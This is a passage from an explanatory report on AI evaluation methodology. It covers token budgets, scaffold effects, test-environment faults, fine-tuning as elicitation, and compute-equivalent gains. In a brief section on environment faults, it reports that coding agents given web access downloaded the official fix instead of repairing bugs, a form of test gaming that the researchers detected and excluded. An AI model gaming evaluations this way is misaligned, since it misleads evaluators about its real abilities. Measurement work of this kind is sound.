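A large token budget can also be divided among several shorter attempts. Splitting the full budget into ten attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, because hard maths problems need long attempts. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget.

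### How the limit changes the trend

AISI measures progress in cybersecurity with a time horizon. It uses small hacking challenges and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in that person's time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

AISI had estimated that the horizon of the leading models, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. It then found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The higher limit raised the leading model's horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

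AISI gives no doubling time for the higher limit. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 gives 2.9 months, but the two numbers describe different periods, so that result would be unreliable.

A higher limit makes the trend steeper only if it helps newer models proportionally more. In this example, the newest model has AISI's two horizons and the older model's are invented:

| Token limit | Model released a year ago | Newest model | Doubling time |
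|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 6 months |
| 50 million | 1.5 hours | 14 hours | 3.7 months |

The higher limit triples the older model's horizon and multiplies the newer one's by seven. If it had multiplied both by seven, the doubling time would have stayed at six months.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's score rose with extra tokens once the model had begun to solve tasks. Newer models' scores rose faster on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but there was little or no such pattern on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench. AISI's broader statement that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute is therefore well supported for some kinds of work, including the cybersecurity tasks behind its own trend, but not for all.

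### Longer tasks use more tokens

It is natural for a long task to use more tokens than a short one, just as it takes a person more hours. AISI compared human working times with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, on 78 of its own hacking challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵇ,

with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0. As a rough guide, a one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. (These round figures rise faster than the formula does, so they indicate only the general scale.) The comparison covers only tasks that some agent solved, and individual tasks varied widely around the trend.

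A flat token limit rules out the longest tasks first, because a limit of 2.5 million tokens may be generous for a ten-minute task but far too small for a ten-hour one. As models improve, more of the tasks they could solve need more tokens than the limit allows, so measured progress slows. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a limit of 2.5 million would have recorded only failures.

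A limit of 50 million tokens has the same flaw, but it takes effect on longer tasks. By the formula, a 20-fold larger budget should be enough for tasks 20 to 72 times longer, yet the leading model's horizon grew only sevenfold. The agents must have failed many of the longer tasks for reasons other than the token limit.

Raising the token limit adds expense, but the amounts are small compared with expert pay. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An expert paid $50 an hour would cost $1,000 for a 20-hour task. Instead of setting a flat limit, an evaluator could let the agent spend as much on each task as a person would cost, which METR describes as a natural choice in its 2026 review of ways to measure agents.

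### The same model in different scaffolds

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples in which changing an agent's scaffold seems to have a large effect. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

Gaps like this are hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between runs of the same test. Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They also point out that most scaffold comparisons run each scaffold only once.

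Controlled comparisons have mostly found small average differences between scaffolds. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested two models on 80 private programming tasks, running each with its developer's scaffold and with a neutral one called deepagents. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% with Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% with deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% with deepagents, a difference of 1.25 points in each case.

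*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% to 50%, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% to 46%. For the same model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds.

Neither study was large enough to rule out moderate effects. The 95% interval for Opus in Arjmandi's study ran from −10.0 to +7.5 points. Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task study would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

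Their own experiment is stronger because it includes repeat runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the result of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%. On a set of 445 other tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons.

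*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three open-weight models in three scaffolds. Across 642 tasks, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the choice of model 2.7%, while differences between tasks explained 32%.

### Where small averages mislead

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower with Anthropic's scaffold than with the neutral one on 61 tasks from real software projects, but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with one Qwen model, but 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks.

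Model rankings can also depend on the scaffold, more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent model rankings were across scaffolds. The reliability score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the interval for the second score was very wide (0.004 to 0.577).

Similar scores can also require very different numbers of tokens. In Vats and Golev's study, Qwen had almost the same success rate in two scaffolds, but used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and about 1.15 million in OpenCode. The averages per attempted task were about 14,000 and 570,000. A limit of 100,000 tokens per task would probably have lowered OpenCode's score substantially and hardly affected Goose's. The scores were similar partly because the evaluators limited time and not tokens.

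Some of this 40-fold difference may come from how scaffolds count tokens. A provider can cache text that the model has already processed and charge less to process it again. Some scaffolds count these cached tokens as input tokens, and others list them separately. Arjmandi missed this at first and had to correct the study's published cost figures. The same mistake in a token limit would let one agent process more tokens than another.

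### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. An agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on whether it succeeds and how many actions it needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests OpenAI's models in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second, the adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

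GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail about the previous version, at every setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | Adapter | Cost |
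|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter scored at least 35 points higher than the standard scaffold at every setting and cost less each time, so a bigger budget does not explain the gain. Scores with the standard scaffold rose steadily from low to maximum effort, and an evaluator who had seen only those results might have concluded that Astra mainly needed even more reasoning. Keeping the reasoning it had already done mattered more. A curve of scores across budgets therefore measures performance with only one scaffold.

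The choice of scaffold can also decide which model comes first. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79% with the standard scaffold, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's list of results, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per release, GPT-6.2 leads Fable by 100% to 97.7%.

That list can also exaggerate progress over time. It shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a gain of about 92 points. But the July figure came from a setup that discarded the model's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains, and the September figure came from the adapter. With the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, which is still a very large gain of about 55 points in two months.

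ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold by arguing that it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI had argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. The two settings in OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize now reports both scores with clear labels, which is sensible because the standard score compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do in software designed for it.

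### Why the effect is sometimes large

No study has directly tested why the scaffold matters so much on ARC-AGI-3 and so little in most coding comparisons. The most likely explanation is that the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discards reasoning the model could have used later in the game, while the coding scaffolds all give the model access to its earlier work, at least until the conversation gets very long. The coding scaffolds also all let the model run commands. Features beyond these add little on average, which would explain why the minimal mini-SWE-agent does as well as much more elaborate products.

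Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, created a similar shortage in a coding test by limiting the model to reading 20,480 tokens at a time, much less than current models normally can. One version of the scaffold supplied the full conversation in order, while the other shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent got stuck. The agent fully solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second.

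The case in which OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind also fits. Liu and Han link the deficit to responses that an output limit cut off and that OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue. They also found OpenCode 14 points ahead with a DeepSeek model. The cause of that lead is less clear, so lost information probably isn't the only reason scaffolds matter.

If an agent fails a long task in a scaffold that discards the model's earlier reasoning, the failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

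### Faults in the test environment

Computers, networks and supporting software can also change an agent's score. Evaluators rarely mean to test these, but they are part of the protocol.

How a study scores runs that reach a time limit can change its results. Arjmandi limited each run to 20 minutes and graded whatever code the agent had written by then. Of the 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a correct solution. An earlier plan for the study would have counted all 81 as failures.

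Internet access can inflate scores. In Liu and Han's early trials, agents could use the web, and in 71% of runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the official fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access. Otherwise, they would have reported high scores that reflected the ability to look up the answer and were not a lower bound on the ability to repair bugs.

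Smaller faults affect only some scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes 13 runs that failed because two of the scaffolds gave the agent a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) from the marking software's.

A software defect can change a study's main result. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a simple agent loop with two scaffolds that plan before acting. GAIA tests general assistant tasks, such as finding facts online and reading files. On its harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 14 points when failed runs counted as wrong answers. A defect had caused many of the failures, mostly in the planning scaffolds, and excluding the affected runs widened the gap to 28 points.

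The 28-point figure is not very reliable. A third analysis, limited to questions that every combination of model and scaffold had completed at least once, gave results close to the first. The simple loop also had a web browser while the other two had a search tool, so tools may account for part of the gap. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which could make a separate planning step more helpful than usual.

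### One number or a curve

If a score depends on the budget, an evaluator has to choose what to report. METR sets out the options by treating an agent's score as a function of its spending, s(x), where *x* can be money, tokens or time. These are some of them:

| Metric | Definition | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s(x) at one chosen *x* | Scores are still rising at that point |
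| Score at plateau | s(x) where more spending adds almost nothing | Scores never level off |
| Spending at a fixed score | The smallest *x* that reaches a target score | The agent can't reach the target |
| Returns to spending | How fast s(x) rises with *x* | The rise follows no regular pattern |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest *x* at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget | The agent is better at every budget |

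Evaluators usually report the score at a fixed level of spending, which METR considers adequate if scores level off early. Scores on HealthBench do. On Terminal-Bench and AISI's hacking challenges, every model was still improving at the highest limit, so a single score leaves out much of how performance changes with spending.

The main argument for reporting a curve of score against token budget is that it shows how close a lower bound the score is. If the curve is still climbing at the end, the agent can do more than the last point shows, while a flat end means that more tokens would add little in that scaffold. In AISI's study with Irregular, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A curve is also useful to readers with different budgets, such as a small company and a well-funded attacker, and it stays useful as tokens get cheaper.

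Evaluators can plot scores across token budgets from a single set of runs at the largest budget by recording how many tokens the agent had used when it solved each task. McFadyen and colleagues built their curve this way. METR warns that this isn't quite the same as running a separate test at each budget, because an agent that knows it has few tokens may work differently. The curve may therefore understate scores at small budgets.

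Keeping one token limit has the usual advantages of a fixed protocol, and it's much cheaper if the limit is low. A low limit can also make differences between strong models easier to measure. METR quotes AISI's explanation that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. Scores near 100% for every model would be closer to their true abilities but useless for ranking them.

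The two approaches work well together. An evaluator can keep one fixed budget for comparisons over time, publish it with the score, and run the leading models at a much higher budget to see how much the standard test misses. To choose the higher budget, AISI describes a measure that Irregular proposed, the cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the agent to solve much, falls as successes become more common, and rises again when most of the extra money goes on attempts that are already hopeless. The budget at the lowest point gives the most successes for the money. Someone looking for the limits of a dangerous capability would need to test larger budgets, because the hardest tasks may require them.

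Tests with smaller token budgets may also be able to predict part of the curve. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues note that average success tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. Their explanation is that an agent's chance of solving any one task rises fairly sharply around a certain number of tokens, but that number varies by task, so the average over many tasks rises smoothly.

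The researchers' full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion tokens in total. With their statistical model, they could tell successive generations of language models apart using only 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. But they could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so evaluators still need some runs with high token limits.

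## Whether training on a task before the test reveals ability or adds it

Unlike prompts, token budgets and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. This makes it the strongest common form of elicitation and the hardest to distinguish from teaching the model a new ability.

Suppose two base models each score 25% on a four-option medical exam, the score expected from guessing. An evaluator trains one of them on a hundred solved questions from other subjects, and it begins to name a letter instead of writing more questions. The evaluator trains the other on a million medical questions with explanations. Both models then score 60%. The first model must already have had the medical knowledge it needed, because the hundred examples contained no medicine. The second could have learned everything it needed from the million examples. The evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether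 training revealed ability or added it.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as training that makes a model more likely to show behaviours it could already practically produce within a finite budget. Creation is training that adds new behaviours to that set. Without the limit to what is practical, almost any behaviour would count as one the model could already produce, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability.

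The size of a gain doesn't settle the question either. Some training methods reward good answers and penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would then be right 96% of the time, although it could already produce every one of those answers. If it had been right once in a trillion attempts, the same training would only raise that to about one in 45 million.

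### Tests for telling them apart

One possible test is how much data the improvement takes. Eliciting an ability should take little data, because the examples only need to show the model which of its abilities to use. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" could all be correct replies. A single example may show the model which kind of reply the task requires.

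They propose a measure in bits. Just before the model trains on example *i*, the evaluator records how surprising the correct answer is to it, ℓᵢ = −log₂(probability the model gave that answer). Let L be the finished model's average surprise at the answers to new questions. The excess description length (EDL) over *n* examples is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

This estimates how much information the model absorbed from the examples, counting only what helps it with new questions. Random training answers contain no such information, so the expected total is zero however long the training lasts.

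A simplified example shows how the measure separates the two cases. One model knows its subject but is unsure which of eight answer formats to use, and the first example settles it. Another knows the format but none of 10,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,000 equally likely answers, and it remembers a fact perfectly after seeing it once. The format takes 3 bits in total and the facts about 100,000. If the examples are random draws, the average number of bits per example is:

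| Training examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the format | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Learning the facts | 0.05 | 0.47 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The figure for the format falls from the start, while the figure for the facts rises until the model has seen most of them, because until then it still fails on most new questions. Donoway and colleagues report the same two patterns in experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they first taught a model multiplication in operator notation. After that, training on a task that had looked like teaching looked like eliciting, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

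The amount of data needed can still be a misleading measure of whether a model already had an ability. Qu needed only 100 worked sequences to give a small model its first successes at combining two operations, which was more than a change of format. The amount also depends on the training method, so a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) can make an existing ability seem to need a lot of data to bring out. Many tasks involve both a format and a subject, and Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself so that the format doesn't obscure the model's ability in the subject.

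Learning speed can also suggest whether training reveals an ability or adds it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that a model learned the identifier codes of medical terms faster and more accurately when it had some knowledge of them beforehand, even though it could not yet reliably produce them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference for behaviours in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Bringing out a behaviour the model already has can require training fewer parameters than teaching it a new one, but the difference disappears when all the parameters are trained.

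Another test is whether the improvement transfers to problems that the training didn't cover. If training on geography questions raises a model's chemistry score, the training can't have taught it chemistry. But a newly learned general skill can transfer too. A model that has just learned long division will do better on physics problems that require it. A lack of transfer is also ambiguous, because training may bring out an existing ability only in the form the model practised.

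An evaluator can also give the same training to a weaker model. If the weaker model gains as much as the stronger one, the ability may well have come from the training data. If only the stronger model gains, it probably contributed something of its own, but that could be a better ability to learn rather than hidden knowledge. The comparison also fails if one model has already had similar training, since that model has less left to gain.

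### Giving 56 models the same training

Models often differ in their earlier training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. This doesn't require leaked test questions, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7, for instance, included instruction data in the initial training run, while Google and Meta used benchmark results to choose the training data for Gemma and Llama 3.

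Developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. The researchers therefore divided 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023. They tested all of them on MMLU and GSM8K with five-shot prompts and fitted this formula:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. For older models, accuracy stays at the guessing level until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises in a straight line with slope α. The term θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same training compute.

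The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the formula again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The version published in 2025 by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gives these results, where R² is the share of the variation in scores that the formula explains:

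| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead before fine-tuning | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Difference after fine-tuning | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| R² before | 0.943 | 0.901 |
| R² after | 0.989 | 0.958 |

The remaining differences were not statistically significant. Older models had caught up, often starting at random guessing and gaining ten points or more, while newer models gained comparatively little.

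As a check, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of each older model. The fine-tuned copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had led older ones. After both groups received further training on the same data, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

The newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have been mostly skill with the multiple-choice format. When the researchers removed the lettered options and scored MMLU by which answer text the model assigned the highest probability, newer models had no significant lead. They also had none on ARC Challenge (school science questions) or HellaSwag with the same kind of scoring. Rewriting those two tests with lettered options produced a lead about as large as the one on lettered MMLU. Newer models were evidently better at choosing a letter but did not necessarily know more, so for MMLU the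 fine-tuning probably revealed knowledge that older models already had.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning was extensive enough to teach a good deal of school maths. The 600,000 problems contain about 200 million tokens, and each model went through them three times. The result is good evidence that task training explains the newer models' lead, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability the older models already had or added a new one.

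### Thresholds and slopes after training

Fine-tuning also changed the shape of the scaling curves. Before fine-tuning, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 10²² operations of training compute, the scale of a model called Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 17 times fewer, which is the scale of Pythia 410M.

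Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fitted a straight line, with no threshold, to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Its R² rose from 0.63 to 0.95 after the models trained on the 64,000 examples. An ability that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models now improved fairly steadily with compute, and the pattern was similar on GSM8K.

Some researchers had attributed such thresholds to accuracy being an all-or-nothing measure. But the sharp rise on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives the right answer. The curve became smoother when they removed the lettered options, without fine-tuning. The threshold on the standard chart was therefore largely the point at which models learned to handle lettered questions.

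Fine-tuning also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at any given level of compute, and every Pythia model scored close to chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Models trained since November 2023 had also raised the best score available at each level of compute, but fine-tuning shrank this improvement to about a sixth of its original size.

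The adjustment removed only part of the newer models' lead on some tests, cutting it by 19% on MMLU-Pro and by 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Poorly matched training data may partly explain this, since most of the multiple-choice training questions had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

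The method also assumes that task training eventually stops helping. If training kept helping, a model that started with more of it would keep its lead however much more all the models received.

### Rankings after equal training

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, using at most 50,000 examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

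They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ. Without ties, it is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Protocol | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 0.52 | 76% |
| Five-shot, no fine-tuning | 0.61 | about 80% |
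| Zero-shot after fine-tuning | 0.76 | 88% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It rose most for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74. Putting five worked examples in the prompt also raised agreement, which makes sense if they are a weaker form of the same preparation.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the fine-tuned score as a measure of a model's potential. Base models that predicted ordinary text better before fine-tuning strongly tended to rank higher on the benchmarks afterwards (τ = 0.78). Fine-tuning therefore seems to expose differences that already existed. But one of those differences may be how quickly a model learns, so a high score after training doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

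Much of the agreement comes from comparing models of very different sizes. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised τ only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked more than a third of the pairs of models differently. Someone choosing between models of similar size would therefore get much less help than the overall τ suggests.

The choice of benchmarks may also have raised the agreement. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning, and a sixth whose original ranking conflicted with nearly all the others. But random error in small tests doesn't seem to explain the result, because τ rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions.

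### Equal training is also a fixed protocol

Giving every model the same training before the test adds the training data, the number of passes and the learning rate to the things the protocol fixes. The resulting score measures what a model can do after that training, whereas an ordinary score measures its default behaviour. The score after training is more relevant to a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work, and the ordinary score to a person who will use the model as released.

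The same training can also suit some models better than others, just as the same prompt can. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning with their standard settings lowered the accuracy of the Qwen 2 models and four others, including Llama 3 8B, so they used a smaller learning rate for those models. This was reasonable, like the extra instruction that Mai and Liang gave Claude 3, but it meant that the training was no longer identical. As a further check, they gave each newer model its best learning rate out of five, and the newer and older models still differed by no more than half a point on MMLU.

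Zhang and colleagues built some of this flexibility into their method. They tried three learning rates for every model, chose the version that did best on separate validation questions, and kept the original score in the rare cases where training didn't help. Because this search let the settings differ between models, it brings each score closer to the best that model can do.

Compute and access limit how widely evaluators can use the method. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 GPU hours, while testing them took about 400. Many benchmarks have no training set. Some companies also do not make it easy to fine-tune their commercial models, so the method is hardest to apply to many of the models people most want to compare.

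### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In March 2024, METR made an early attempt to measure improvements from post-training and scaffolding on the same scale. It tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions using the web.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training (June 2023 version), simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
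| The same post-trained model, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR itself added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised performance by a further 8 points, but the gain was not statistically significant.

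METR gave two reasons why its estimates might be too high:

- It chose tasks that it expected to be of suitable difficulty for these agents, and included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one. This may have inflated the differences between agents.
- It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% was probably lower than it needed to be.

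METR also gave reasons why its estimates of the gains from elicitation might be too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI might have left more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it had not tried several obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It had also put most of its effort into GPT-4 and little into GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two models and made the gains from elicitation look small by comparison.

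The experiment can't show how much of the 25-point rise came from elicitation, because METR didn't vary OpenAI's training data. The training may have taught GPT-4 how to use tools as well as making it more willing to follow instructions. The small gain from scaffolds is also weak evidence about later agents. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, whereas some agents in AISI's 2026 tests were still improving at 50 million.

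### Can fine-tuning estimate the ceiling?

A score measured after fine-tuning may be too low or too high as an estimate of the original model's best possible performance. It may be too low because different data, a better learning rate or a different answer format might have worked better. For example, if a model is trained to answer immediately with a letter, its performance with a chain of thought remains untested. The score may be too high because fine-tuning may have added an ability that the original model lacked. In that case, it is still a lower bound on what someone can achieve with the model, the data and the training budget, but not on what the model could do before fine-tuning.

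An evaluator can reduce both problems by letting the permitted protocols include a limited amount of training, such as 1,000 examples and $100 of computing, and plotting the score against the number of examples. If the score rises steeply over the first hundred examples and then levels off, the model probably had most of the ability already. If scores level off at about the same value across several training methods and kinds of example, that value is a reasonable estimate of the maximum score for that type of protocol. The MMLU results come fairly close to this pattern, because older and newer models ended up on the same line after very different earlier training.

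If the score keeps rising over hundreds of thousands of examples, the training is probably adding ability rather than revealing it, and the curve doesn't set an upper limit on what the original model could do. Donoway and colleagues list as an open question whether one can predict the highest achievable performance from the early part of training.

For misuse, the resources needed to get an ability out of a model matter more than whether training reveals the ability or adds it. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability, while teaching a new one takes more information. For a model with downloadable weights, the attacker's resources should therefore determine how much training evaluators do before the test, as they determine the rest of the protocol.

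## Expressing a gain from a better protocol as extra training compute

Nine extra points on a maths test and nine on a reading test aren't necessarily equal improvements, because the first might take twice the training compute and the second a thousand times as much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted the gains from prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a score as much as the method does.

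### From points to compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute, with the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that training would take to reach *p\** without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In steps 1 and 3, the developer should have split compute between model size and training data as efficiently as possible. Otherwise the result partly measures wasteful training.

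Step 3 is the difficult one, because usually nobody has trained a model of exactly the right size. If scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, by *s* points for each tenfold increase, then a method that adds *g* points has

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C = 10^(g/s).

Suppose a score rises 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute and a method adds 9 points. On this test, the method raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(9/12), or about 5.6.

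Small errors in the score become large errors in the gain, because the gain is exponential in the points. If the 9 points have a margin of 3 either way, the gain could be anywhere from 3.2 to 10. Gains calculated from loss (how badly the model predicts each token of ordinary text, on average) are more stable, because loss falls smoothly as compute grows. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a 1% change in the part of the loss that training can reduce changes the compute-equivalent gain by about 3%. The gain can also be less than 1. One model in that study, trained on repeated text, did only as well as a model trained on fresh text with two-thirds of the compute.

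### When the curve is flat

The same 9-point method looks very different on tests where extra training compute helps less. These numbers are also invented:

| Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | Compute-equivalent gain of a 9-point method |
|---|---|
| 12 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 billion |
| 0 | No finite value |

If the curve is flat, no amount of training compute would reach the new score, so C′ doesn't exist. For example, PaLM's scores on the last-letters task stayed near 0% with standard prompts. A new protocol matters most in such cases, because training a larger model can't replace it, but the measure can't be used to quantify the gain. A very high value may mean that a method is excellent or only that scaling does little on that test.

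Many agent scaffolds raise the same problem. A model without tools can't browse the web, whatever its size, so Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for several of the scaffolds they reviewed. They suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead.

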